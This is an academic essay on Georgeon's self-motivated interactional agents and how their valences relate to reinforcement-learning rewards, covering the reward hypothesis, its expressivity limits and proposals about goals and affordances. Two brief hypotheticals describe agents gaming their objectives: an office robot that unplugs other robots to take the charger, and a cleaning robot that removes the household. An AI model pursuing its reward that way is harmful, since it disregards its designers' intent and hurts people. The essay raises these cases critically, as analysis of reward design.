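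Ernest's votes reproduce this calculation only when Ernest has tried both options equally often. With 14 free moves and one bump in memory, moving straight ahead scores 14 × 5 − 10 = 60. Turning and then moving, if it has succeeded 15 times, also scores 15 × 4 = 60, so the two options tie when the risk of a bump is exactly 1 in 15. If Ernest has instead moved straight ahead 30 times and bumped on three of them, the risk is 1 in 10, which is too high to justify moving ahead. Yet moving ahead scores 27 × 5 − 30 = 105, which beats the 60 for turning first. Because the votes are totals rather than averages, Ernest tends to keep doing whatever it has done often, as long as the results have been tolerable. This helps to explain both the settled habits and the dead ends in the experiments.

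### Where Piaget's two processes appear

Assimilation happens when Ernest selects what to do. If the last few interactions match the beginning of a stored sequence, Ernest treats the present situation as a case of one it knows and applies that sequence. The rest of the situation doesn't affect the choice, just as the colour of the spoon didn't affect the infant's grasp.

Accommodation is easiest to see when a sequence is interrupted. In the same run, Ernest had learned the sequence "touch an empty square, then move forward". On its 72nd cycle, it tried this sequence but touched a wall. The program stopped the sequence there and stored both what Ernest had actually done (touched a wall, valence −1) and the fact that the intended sequence could fail with that valence. Moving forward without touching would have had a valence of −5. In the next vote, the sequence that began with a touch had the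 advantage, and from then on Ernest touched before it moved.

In one respect, Ernest fits Piaget's account more closely than Drescher's program does. Its sequences carry their own valence, so having a sequence with positive valence is already a reason to carry it out, much as Piaget's infants grasp because they can. But Ernest shares a weakness with Drescher's program. It forms new pairs after every cycle, whether or not it met resistance, and never reshapes an old sequence. New sequences instead compete with old ones, and the counts determine which is used. *An Algorithm for Self-Motivated Hierarchical Sequence Learning* presents a related mechanism as an illustration of Piaget's account of early development, which is about as strong a claim as the mechanism supports.

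### Loops, corridors and targets

Georgeon and Ritter first put Ernest in a small square loop around a single block of wall. It could turn left or right, touch the square ahead or try to move into it. They ran the experiment 100 times, wiping its memory between runs and stopping each run once Ernest settled into a repeating pattern.

Ernest learned to circle the loop in 86 of 100 runs, and in the other 14 it settled into a pattern that did not take it all the way round. It needed 72 cycles on average. Its final pattern averaged 1.92 per step, compared with −0.93 for an agent that learned nothing and −0.38 for one that could learn only pairs of primitive interactions. In 22 runs, Ernest found the best possible pattern, two moves and a turn, which scores 3 per step.

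In 48 of the 100 runs, the final pattern had a total valence of 9, but it took three steps in some runs, four in others and five in a few. Touching an empty square had a valence of zero in this experiment, so a pattern with one or two needless touches had the same total as the best one. Ernest adds up valences without counting steps, so it did not favor the shorter pattern. Georgeon and Ritter accept that it cannot determine whether its pattern is the best available.

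A second world was a winding corridor, in which Ernest could also touch the squares to its left and right. It stopped bumping into walls after 67 cycles and finished its first full tour on cycle 171. The second tour took 34 more cycles. Georgeon and Sakellariou, in *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, single out a routine Ernest developed for corners. It felt for walls to its left and ahead, found the square on its right empty, then turned and moved into it. At first, touching differed from moving only in its valence. Nobody had told the agent that touching could provide information, but it learned to use touching that way because the penalty for a touch was much smaller than the penalty for a bump.

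The method did less well in open spaces, so Georgeon and Sakellariou gave another agent a crude form of vision, modelled on the eye of the horseshoe crab, which responds to movement. The agent had two pixels, each covering 90 degrees, which registered only a target appearing, getting closer, being reached or disappearing. The first three had positive valences (15, 10 and 15 for each eye) and the last had a valence of −15.

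Agents learned different ways to reach the target in different runs. Some went straight until the target left their field of view, then made a U-turn and lined up with it. Others alternated moves and turns, approaching in a staircase pattern. Once an agent had learned a method, it kept using it when the experimenters added new targets. In one run, the agent took 62 steps to reach the first target. The experimenters added a second at step 75, and the agent reached it 13 steps later. A version with finer movements and a different field of view learned a similar approach with the same valences and algorithm.

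The variety of methods the agent used to approach the target is more surprising than the approach itself. An agent that values seeing a target appear, getting closer to it and reaching it has very little left to discover about what to pursue. It still had to work out how to pursue the target. It also stopped pursuing any target that went behind a wall, since it had no notion that things persist out of sight.

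### The small loop problem

In *A Challenge for Emergent Cognition*, Georgeon (2012) announced a harder test that he had devised with James Marshall. LIRIS's *The Small Loop Challenge* gives the rules. The agent moves around a closed corridor one square wide, with a kink in the upper-right corner. It has six actions and ten possible interactions, and after each action it receives a single bit indicating wall or no wall.

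The rules forbid the designer from building the meaning of an interaction into the program. Swapping the labels "touch wall ahead" and "turn left" throughout the program should leave the behaviour exactly the same. The algorithm must also work for any set of valences, including odd ones. For example, an agent should end up spinning on the spot if turning has a positive valence, and should keep bumping if bumping does.

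LIRIS's own solution program learns to touch ahead before moving and to touch to the side before turning. Its behaviour settles after about 300 steps from one starting position and about 600 from another, because it has difficulty with the kink in the loop. It also keeps touching the square ahead along the whole of the loop's longest side, where a more capable agent would have learned that the way is always clear. An agent that fully solved the problem would represent the corridor in two dimensions and predict that a wall it has touched on its left will be in front of it after a left turn.

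In *Ernest 11.2 in the Small Loop Problem* (2012), Georgeon added a spatial memory that recorded where the agent had touched, moved, bumped and turned. This makes the shape of the corridor easier to learn, but it requires the designer to supply some knowledge of space, which the original agent was supposed to do without.

### Foraging with no liking for food

Hadfi compared a Georgeon-type agent with a reinforcement learning agent in a maze of 8 by 10 squares. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps, and 20 new units of food appeared every 200 steps. In 15 runs, the Georgeon-type agent learned to avoid walls and chose disliked interactions less and less often. Part of Hadfi's evidence is that results varied less between runs over time, which is weaker evidence than a fall in the number of disliked interactions would be.

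The foraging results depended heavily on the maximum length of the agent's sequences. When sequences had at most two interactions, the interactional agent collected 50 to 60 units, compared with about 20 for a reinforcement learning agent that could see only two squares away. As Hadfi allowed longer sequences, the interactional agent did worse and worse. Long sequences take a long time to carry out and evaluate, and they trapped the agent in poor parts of the maze. Making it choose at random half the time improved its results.

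The comparison is less even than it looks, because only the reinforcement learning agent was rewarded for reaching food (5). The interactional agent had valences for stepping forward (10), turning (−0.3) and failing to step (−1), and it collected food because it was moving through a maze full of it. Its early lead shows that valuing forward movement is a good substitute for valuing food when food is everywhere, and its later decline was not a failure by its own valences. Hadfi recognises this difficulty and describes programming such an agent as a search for the valences that would reproduce the desired behaviour. A designer who searches this way still has a success criterion, but applies it before the agent starts to run.

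### Inferring what another agent likes

A single bit per action gives an agent very little to learn from. In the parallel version of radical interactionism, the agent still intends one interaction but enacts a set of them at once. For example, while moving forward, it may also experience "see something red grow larger on the left". The attempt succeeds if the intended interaction is in the set. Gay, Mille and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous construction and exploitation of a spatial memory by a self-motivated agent*, used this version for simulated agents that learned where things were around them and approached or avoided each thing according to the valence of the interactions it made possible.

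The agent does this by learning a signature for each interaction, which is a function that takes the set of interactions just enacted and returns a number between −1 (certain to fail) and 1 (certain to succeed). The signature of eating comes to represent whatever has to be in front of the agent for eating to work. The agent can also work out what it would have to experience now for eating to work after a turn and a step forward, so it can detect food at a distance without any built-in idea of food or distance.

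Gay, Suro and Jamont (2025), in *Interacting with Other Agents Without a-priori Knowledge*, built a simulated shark on these principles, whose prey is a fish that heads for seaweed. The shark chooses the interaction with the highest utility:

uᵢ = νᵢ + β × Σ νₐ × f(d)

Here νᵢ is the valence of interaction i. The sum runs over everything in the shark's memory that i would bring closer. Each contributes the valence νₐ of the interaction it affords, multiplied by f(d), which shrinks as the distance d grows. The distance is the number of interactions needed to reach the thing, and β sets how much distant things matter overall.

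In the demonstration, eating has a valence of 50, moving forward 2 and turning −3. Suppose that β is 0.5 and f(d) is 1/d, and that the shark must start with a right turn to reach the fish. If the fish is four interactions away, turning right is worth −3 + 0.5 × 50/4 = 3.25, more than the 2 for moving forward. If the fish is ten away, turning is worth −0.5, so the shark keeps moving forward. Changing the valence of eating changes how strongly every remembered fish attracts the shark, so a designer could lower it after a meal to produce something like hunger. Georgeon and Sakellariou's agents had been unable to seek food when hungry and water when thirsty.

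The shark can also estimate what the fish likes. It first works out what the surroundings are like from the fish's position, by simulating the movements that would take it there. Then it computes a utility for the fish, using its current guesses about the fish's valences:

u = Σ ν̂ₐ × f(d)

The hat marks the shark's guess, and the distances are now measured from the fish. The shark assumes that the fish, like itself, moves to raise its utility. Suppose the shark guesses that the fish values seaweed at −1, and the fish swims from four steps away to two. With f(d) as 1/d, the fish's estimated utility falls from −0.25 to −0.5. A fish that disliked seaweed would not have swum closer, so the shark raises its guess. After enough corrections, it can predict the fish's path and swim to intercept it.

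In the 2025 demonstration, a shark with this ability turned towards the meeting point, lost sight of the fish and still caught it on the sixth step. Without prediction, the shark trailed behind the fish, which swam just as fast, and could eat it only when it stopped at the seaweed. The demonstration tests only prediction, because Gay, Suro and Jamont supplied the fish's valences instead of having the shark infer them, took the signatures from earlier experiments, and replaced the shark's spatial memory with a fixed program. *An Affordance-Based Intersubjectivity Mechanism to Infer the Behaviour of Other Agents* (Gay, Suro and colleagues, 2023) introduced the inference method, which, according to the later paper, recovered values close to the true ones.

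Two limits follow from the design. First, the shark can detect the fish's attraction to something only if the shark can interact with that thing itself. To let it discover that the fish likes seaweed, the designers gave it a sensation of sliding over the plant, with a valence of 0. Second, the shark's predictions carry over the biases of its own experience and way of deciding, which is reasonable for a fish built on similar lines but riskier for anything else.

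### How far the method scales

All of these worlds are tiny, but even in Georgeon and Ritter's corridor, Ernest formed several hundred sequences per run, and they had to restrict what it remembered to keep the number that low. Without this restriction, everything Ernest had just completed would enter its short-term memory, and the number of sequences it stored or updated in each cycle would be the sum of the numbers for the previous two. Starting from one in each of the first two cycles, that number would reach 832,040 in the 30th. With the restriction, Ernest forms between 0 and 10 new sequences per cycle.

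Open space causes a different problem. When Georgeon and Ritter removed the central block from the first loop, Ernest became less likely to find the circuit, although the circuit was still there. Ernest also tends to get stuck learning ever longer repetitions of a pattern it values, and Georgeon and Ritter suggest adding a form of boredom to break the cycle.

The parallel version handles space better but needs many more interactions. The shark sees three colours on a grid of 15 by 9 positions and can be doing any of five things at the time, which makes 2,025 visual interactions. Georgeon, Lurie and Robertson (2024) extended the approach to three dimensions in *Artificial Enactive Inference in Three-Dimensional World*, but their result was a proof of concept and they still named scaling as a critical challenge. Reinforcement learning agents with memory handle far larger worlds whose state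 they cannot observe. Georgeon's agents are therefore not competitive as learners, but they are of interest because of where their goals come from.

### Judging an agent that has no task

If nobody has set the agent a task, researchers cannot use task performance to judge whether it works. Georgeon and Sakellariou therefore propose seven criteria, and read the record of what the agent did to check whether it meets them.

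Two of them concern valence. Under "objective hedonism", the agent should enact liked interactions more often as it learns, though it need not reach the maximum. Under "hedonistic temperance", it should accept a disliked interaction that leads to better ones and forgo a liked one that leads to worse. The corridor agent met both, since it accepted touching and turning, which it mildly disliked, in order to move more safely.

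The other five concern behaviour. The agent should sort situations into kinds and act accordingly, and it should tell apart situations that feel the same at a given moment. It should adapt to new circumstances without losing what it knew. It should show active perception, acting to find out what situation it is in, as the corridor agent did by touching. It should also show individuation, meaning that different runs of the same program develop different habits, as the target hunters did. The paper's two experiments support all of these except adaptation, for which Georgeon and Ritter briefly report that Ernest reuses its simpler sequences when its world changes.

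*Demonstrating sensemaking emergence in artificial agents* proposes a broader test, under which an agent makes sense of its world if it exploits the world's regularities to satisfy its own motivation, as if it understood at least part of how the world worked. Observers must largely judge for themselves whether an agent acts "as if" it understood. Georgeon and Ritter remark that people who watch Ernest infer enjoyment, pain and hope through empathy. But people see such things in almost any moving triangle, so these inferences are poor evidence of anything in the program.

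The seven criteria resemble a predefined success criterion in that the designer fixes them before the run and an agent can fail them. The first is effectively a performance measure, because it tests whether a total computed from the designer's numbers goes up. The other six test how the agent learns, not what it ends up pursuing, so an agent that hunts targets and one that flees from them could pass equally well. The agent has no access to the criteria and no drive to meet them. They are a standard for the designer's learning mechanism. Georgeon and Sakellariou drew them up partly from their experience of building such agents, so it is not very surprising that the agents do well.

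A second standard operates less openly, through the choice of valences.

| Interaction | Georgeon and Ritter, first loop | Georgeon and Sakellariou, corridor | LIRIS, small loop | Hadfi, maze | Gay and colleagues, shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Bump or fail to move | −5 | −10 | −10 | −1 | −5 |
| Turn | −1 | 0, or −5 towards a wall | −3 | −0.3 | −3 |
| Touch an empty square | 0 | −1 | −1 | none | none |
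| Touch a wall | −1 | 0 | −2 | none | none |
| Eat | none | none | none | none | 50 |

Every designer in the table gave moving a positive valence and bumping a negative one. Georgeon and Ritter report that an agent with a positive valence for turning spins forever, which gives it a good total valence but isn't very interesting to watch. This agent passes the test of objective hedonism perfectly, and looks like a failure only to someone who wanted an agent that explores. Georgeon and Sakellariou state that the designer picks valences to generate interesting behaviour. "Interesting" is much vaguer than "has reached the charger", but it is still a view about what the agent should do, and the designer holds it before the agent starts.

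The agent does contribute patterns of behaviour that the designer's table of valences did not specify, such as the corner routine, the U-turn and the staircase. Georgeon, Robertson and Xue (2020), in *Generating Natural Behaviors using Constructivist Algorithms*, count it as an advantage that low-level preferences under-determine what a device will later do, since this leaves room for individual habits. It also leaves fewer grounds for calling a habit wrong. The agent itself registers a failure when an interaction turns out differently from what it intended, and an observer who knows the valences can work out how much less valence its habits yield than they could. But suppose the office robot, which likes the feel of current, learned to unplug other robots and take their place at the charger. It could score very well on temperance for putting up with several bumps to get there, on active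 perception for feeling its way along the wall to check that a socket was occupied, and on individuation for developing a technique unlike that of any other robot of its model.

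## Is a value on an interaction just a reward?

Mathematically, the valence of an interaction in Georgeon's agents is a reward. Anyone can rewrite one of these agents as a reinforcement learning agent without changing its behaviour, and Georgeon has conceded nearly as much. But rewards differ in what they are computed from, and that affects what a designer has to measure and which mistakes are likely.

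### Valence written as reward

In reinforcement learning, the standard model for an agent that can't see the state of the world is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action, the hidden state changes, and the agent receives an observation and a reward. Hadfi's description of Georgeon's cycle has a counterpart for each part of this model.

| Decision process | Georgeon's agent |
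|---|---|
| Hidden state | s, the state of the world |
| Action | i, the interaction the agent intends |
| Change of state | s′, drawn with probability q |
| Observation | e, the interaction the agent enacts, drawn with probability p |
| Reward | ν(e), the valence of e |

The only real step is to treat the enacted interaction as the observation. The reward then depends on nothing except what the agent has just observed, and the total over n cycles is

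G = ν(e₁) + ν(e₂) + … + ν(eₙ)

This sum is a return with discount factor γ = 1. The valence of a composite interaction is the same sum over fewer steps, and an ordinary reinforcement learner would record the same return for those steps.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, have a name for this case. They speak of "subjective goals" when the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and of "objective goals" when a designer who may see more than the agent supplies it. Their framework has no world states at all, only histories of observations and actions. In it, the worth u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is

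u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

If r is the valence and γ is always 1, this just adds up the valences, so a reward can express any goal that a table of valences can. This holds even though Georgeon's agents never finish, because Bowling and colleagues compare policies that run forever by checking whether one policy's running total eventually stays at least as high as the other's.

Georgeon and Sakellariou accept most of this. They write that their approach can be considered a decision process that consists of "learning a policy function that tends to maximize a reward function over time". They need the words "tends to" because Ernest's voting often selects a good pattern rather than the best one, but Ernest still has a reward even if it doesn't fully maximise it.

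### What is left of the difference

Georgeon and Sakellariou defend their approach by arguing that the usual reinforcement learning algorithms assume too much. Algorithms for fully observable problems need states that the agent can recognise directly. Those for partially observable problems typically need a list of the possible hidden states and a function for estimating which one the agent is in. Ernest has neither, and it works out for itself how far back it has to remember. This distinguishes it from many reinforcement learning algorithms, but not from all of them, since a reinforcement learner with a memory can also learn from raw histories.

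The absence of states matters more for the designer. The office robot's designer can give the feel of current a valence using only the current sensor the robot already carries, without any way to locate the robot. This value no longer depends on the state of the world, so it isn't an external reward in the strict sense, but it is still a reward that somebody chose.

Georgeon's agents also have no end point. Nothing Ernest does completes a task in the way that reaching a goal cell would. Many reinforcement learning problems have no end point either, such as keeping a pole balanced or a building at the right temperature.

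The difference in what the agents learn is more interesting. Ernest stores sequences of interactions and counts of how often they have occurred, and it uses valences when it chooses what to do. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, instead stores one number for each action in each state. That number estimates all the reward to come, so it combines what will happen with how good it is. If the designer reduced the penalty for bumping from −10 to −2, every such number near a wall would be out of date, while Ernest's counts would still be correct and its next vote could use the new penalty. Georgeon and Sakellariou make a broader claim, that with valences knowledge follows from action and with rewards action follows from knowledge. This describes how designers tend to use rewards better than it describes rewards themselves, since reinforcement learners that build a model of the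 world also keep prediction and reward apart. Ernest's knowledge also depends on its valences, because it gets most of its practice at interactions with high valences.

### Why no computation separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that no computational feature distinguishes intrinsic rewards from other rewards. If so, calling valences intrinsic rewards doesn't make them a computationally distinct kind of reward. The source of the signal doesn't distinguish intrinsic rewards, because an animal's nervous system produces all its reward signals, including the one for food. Nor are intrinsic rewards just learned substitutes for food and safety. Infants explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with either, and exploring stays rewarding without further pairing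 with food, while learned rewards fade. They conclude that evolution built in both intrinsic rewards and rewards such as food.

They turn this into a calculation. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole life, for example by how much it ate. The agent never receives this score. It learns from a reward r, and an outer search, which stands for evolution, looks for the reward that produces the fittest agents:

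r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns with r in an environment drawn at random from some set. Fitness is one of the candidate rewards, so the best candidate can't do worse than fitness. The experiments test whether the best candidate does better.

In one of them, the agent lives for 10,000 steps on a 3-by-3 grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the agent can detect it only when standing on it. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent learns a model of this world and plans with it, but the model wrongly assumes that what the agent senses now is all there is to know. The candidate rewards combine two terms:

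r = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this place, so the second term pays for doing things it hasn't done lately.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten, average of 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

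The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that wandered. After its first meal, its model predicted food where it had eaten before, and the agent got stuck. The best reward gave most of its weight to variety, which made the agent visit the corridors in turn, and a little to eating. Without the weight on eating, the agent would have eaten only by accident.

A second experiment produced something like play. Two boxes stood in the corners of a larger grid, and the agent could eat the food in a closed box only by opening it and eating at the next step. In one condition, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards for this condition penalized hunger slightly less when the agent was beside a half-open box (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the foodless period running between the boxes and opening them,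 and were ready when food arrived. Other rewards made agents open boxes even more, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

Singh and colleagues place rewarded behaviors on a continuum according to how directly they affect fitness. Eating is closely tied to fitness and opening empty boxes only distantly, but evolution can make either rewarding, and the learning algorithm treats both rewards as numbers. They explain that intrinsic rewards, which are the more distant kind, help by making up for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a bad model. In the box world, an agent that lived long enough to learn the best policy could manage with a reward for food alone.

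The argument depends on a fitness function, but it can apply even to Georgeon's agents, which seem to have none. If a designer adjusts their valences until the behaviour looks interesting, the designer is carrying out the same search by hand, with "interesting" as the fitness. The foraging agent was judged by a success criterion throughout, although no one could have discovered this from its memory.

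### What a reward can't express

If valences are rewards, then any limit on rewards is also a limit on valences. Sutton stated the reward hypothesis in 2004: everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received number. If the hypothesis is true, there are no such limits. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when it holds for a goal. They treat a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. A reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions.

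| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the goal ranks one higher or counts them as equal. |
| Transitivity | If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B in the same proportion with a third prospect C leaves their order unchanged. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C ranks equal to B. |
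| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t before both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), from 0 to 1. |

The first four are the axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which lets us write the value of a history as a sum over its steps.

Sensible goals can break these conditions. Suppose the office robot should run as many errands as it can, provided that on average it ends the day with at least as much charge as it began. It can choose among three plans. Plan A completes 2 errands and leaves the charge unchanged. Plan B completes 6 errands and uses 40 points of charge. Under plan C, the robot stays at the charger, runs no errands and gains 40 points. The goal ranks A above B because B fails the charge requirement. Now suppose the robot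 tosses a fair coin each morning to decide between its plan and C. A mixed with C averages 1 errand and gains 20 points, while B mixed with C averages 3 errands and leaves the charge unchanged. Both mixtures meet the requirement, so the goal now ranks the one containing B higher, which violates independence. No reward can reproduce this reversal, because the expected reward of a fair mixture is the average of its parts. If A scores more than B, then A mixed with C also scores more than B mixed with C. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

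*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) starts from the desired behaviour and examines whether a reward can express it. It considers tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. Each type includes some tasks that no reward on single steps can capture. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that construct such a reward for a given task or determine that none exists.

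In one type of counterexample, a robot alternates between two junctions, whichever way it turns, and its task is to turn one way at the first and the other way at the second. Left-right and right-left are both acceptable. For both to earn the most reward, left and right must earn the same at the first junction, and likewise at the second. But then left-left earns just as much, so the reward doesn't rule it out. Valences have the same problem, because the value of a composite interaction is only the sum of the values of its parts. The designer could avoid this by defining a new interaction, "turn the opposite way from last time", which amounts to adding the robot's last turn to the state.

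The other type of counterexample, in which two policies differ only in what they do in a place the agent never reaches, is less convincing. Bowling and colleagues point out that these policies lead to identical histories, so someone who cares about outcomes has no reason to prefer one over the other.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that the 2021 paper gave a counterexample for each type of task but no general conditions for when rewards can express a task. It derives such conditions for three classes of task: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. It finds that rewards on single steps cannot express most of the tasks in each class. An example of a modal task is making sure that the robot can always get back to its charger, whether or not it goes. This is a requirement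 about an affordance, and a designer who can use only rewards or valences would in general have to approximate it.

### Whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) goes further than the reward hypothesis. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Its example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. The robot would need to perceive dirt, remember where the utensils go, follow conversations to predict the next mess, and persuade children to make less of it, so a single reward would produce all these abilities.

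Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. A designer has to supply constraints to prevent this. Glukhov accepts that these can go into the reward, but then they come from the designer's intelligence rather than the robot's pursuit of cleanliness. The designer would also have to check them again whenever a toddler or a parakeet joined the household.

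Glukhov's argument doesn't refute the claim about intelligence, because a robot that disposed of a whole family would need a good deal of perception, memory and planning, as Silver and colleagues predicted. It does show that a reward sufficient to produce ability may be far from sufficient to produce what its designer wanted. Valences are no safer, because a robot that likes the feel of wiping a clean surface has no more reason to avoid harming the household.

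Silver and colleagues also claimed that the pursuit of reward would be enough to produce language in its full richness. Large language models have learned language mostly by imitation, which shows that reward is not the only way to learn it but doesn't refute the claim that reward is enough.

### Learning with no solution to find

In a later position paper, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to three habits of the field: modelling environments in detail without an agreed model of an agent, treating learning as the search for a solution, and assuming the reward hypothesis. They would drop the first two and qualify the third. They worry that anyone who writes a reward accepts the five conditions, usually without noticing. Completeness, for instance, requires a common measure for comparing a walk on the beach with a breakfast.

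The second habit, which is most relevant to agents without a task, is to treat learning as something an agent can finish. An agent plays backgammon or Go until it plays well enough, and then it can stop learning. This view seems natural partly because every standard, fully observable decision process has at least one optimal policy that never needs to change. Abel and colleagues would rather study learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving with no expected endpoint.

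Georgeon's agents have no task to finish, but that doesn't mean they keep learning. Ernest soon fell into a fixed pattern in its first loop. An agent can also keep adapting forever in pursuit of one unchanging reward, if the world around it keeps changing. Adaptation therefore doesn't replace reward, but it does remove the standard way of judging a learner. Researchers often measure regret, the reward an agent has lost compared with the best policy. Abel and colleagues ask whether this and similar measures still apply when there is no best policy to find, but they leave the question open. Georgeon and Sakellariou's seven criteria are one attempt at an answer.

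In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) object that Abel and colleagues never define adaptation, and they propose evolution as the model. They describe evolution as two processes. One improves performance on a known objective. The other produces variety without any objective, in three ways: organisms move into new niches to escape competition, they change their surroundings and so create new problems, and anything that meets a minimal criterion, such as surviving, continues however badly it compares with the rest.

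They then argue that living things break two of Bowling's conditions. Completeness fails, they say, because evolution produces forms of life that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers. That is true, but it doesn't show that any single grasshopper has incomplete preferences. They say independence fails because bodily needs are limits, not quantities to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget, which has the same form as the robot's proviso about charge. The mathematics is right, but only for limits on an average. An animal that overheats dies whatever its average temperature, and a designer can represent this with an ordinary reward that stops at death. The paper doesn't settle the empirical question of whether animals keep risk budgets.

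Hamidi and Deacon are more persuasive about where goals come from. Adding curiosity to an agent, they write, merely serves to "replace one human-designed objective with another". Appealing to the body's needs doesn't settle the question either, since something must have set the levels the body defends. Evolution set them, but evolution presupposes organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. They try to end this regress with thermodynamics, using chemical systems that build the conditions of their own persistence, but admit that they haven't shown how such a process would work in a brain. If they are right, then valences, curiosity and external rewards are all goals that come from outside the agent. So is a minimal criterion that an engineer writes into a program, because a test fixed in advance for who gets to continue is very close to a success criterion.

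### Three attempts to change the formalism

Other researchers have tried to alter the mathematics itself, so that possibilities for action, or goals, take over some of the work of reward. The most conservative of these attempts is a theory of affordances by Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*. They start from an intent, which is the result an action is supposed to have. Driving forward, for instance, has the intent of ending up one cell ahead. An action is afforded in a state s if what actually happens is close enough to the intent:

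d(Iₐ(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε

Iₐ(s) is the intended distribution of next states, P is the real one, d measures the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the tolerance. If the robot moves ahead nine times in ten in a clear corridor, the distance there is 0.1. When the robot faces a wall, the distance is 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, driving forward is an affordance in the corridor but not at the wall. This is close to Piaget's scheme, which consists of a situation, an activity and an expected result.

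The agent then plans only with the actions that each state affords, so it has less to consider. In grid worlds, this made planning much faster once the grid was more than about 15 cells wide. Affordances also helped with learning. Khetarpal and colleagues trained models to predict movement in a small box with a wall across it, then tested them on a longer step than any in training. For a long step away from the wall, only one of five ordinary models predicted well, while all five that had learned affordances did. For a long step into the wall, ordinary models could predict that the agent would pass straight through. The models with affordances classified the step as impossible and made no prediction.

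Planning with intents in place of the true probabilities lowers the value by at most 2εγRmax/(1 − γ)², where Rmax is the largest reward for one step. This guarantee is weak unless the mismatch ε is very small. With γ at 0.9 and Rmax at 1, the maximum value of any policy is 10. An ε of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 1.8, and an ε of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 18, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum value.

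None of this changes the reward function. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that a coffee machine affords making coffee even when the agent has an upset stomach and the reward for drinking it is negative. Affordances describe which actions are possible, and the reward is used to choose among them, which agrees with Gibson. The designer also supplied the intents in their experiments, though Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn them.

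A more radical proposal defines states in terms of the goal. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) defines a goal as Bowling and colleagues do, as a ranking of distributions over experiences, but doesn't require all five conditions. Distributions that the goal ranks as equal form one "telic state", from the Greek for an end or purpose. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) illustrates the idea with six routes to a park. For somebody who only wants to get there, all six belong to one telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the same six split into two telic states, one for the routes that pass the café and one for those that don't.

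Learning then means changing the policy until the experiences it produces fall within the desired telic state S. The distance still to go is

min over P in S of KL(P ‖ P_π)

where P_π is the distribution of experiences under the present policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose an agent has ten pulls on two levers, of which the left wins 80 per cent of the time and the right 20 per cent, and its goal is to win five times on average. Pulling each lever half the time brings the distance to zero. A reward for winning would make it pull the left one every time and win eight. No other reward would express the goal either. A fair mixture of always winning twice and always winning eight times averages five wins, so the goal ranks it above both of its parts, while its expected reward must lie between theirs. Maximising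 reward is thus one kind of goal among many in this scheme.

The 2024 paper used the scheme to infer goals from the behaviour of rats choosing between two wells of sugar water. It fitted each rat's goal as a weighting of short delays, large amounts and a preferred side. The weights on delay and amount were significantly larger than for simulated rats that chose at random. This could help people infer an agent's goal when they haven't given it one, though the researchers had to decide beforehand which features a rat might care about.

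The scheme is less successful at explaining where goals come from. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon point out that choosing goals by their value is circular, since the goal determines value. They suggest that an agent should instead choose goals for which it can reach every telic state through a series of small changes to its policy. If a state is too far off, their algorithm inserts an intermediate one, much as a chess player who can't yet plan a checkmate aims to control the centre of the board. But the algorithm only refines a goal that someone has already supplied. And if reachability were the only criterion, the agent would do best to care about nothing, because it would then have a single telic state and already be in it. They avoid this result by weighing fine distinctions against the effort of reaching the resulting states, but this doesn't explain why the agent should want fine distinctions.

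Thomas Ringstrom would remove the reward function. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the reward hypothesis holds back progress on long problems made of many parts. Its example is the video game Zelda, for which nobody knows how to break a reward-maximising solution into reusable pieces, even with a perfect model of the game.

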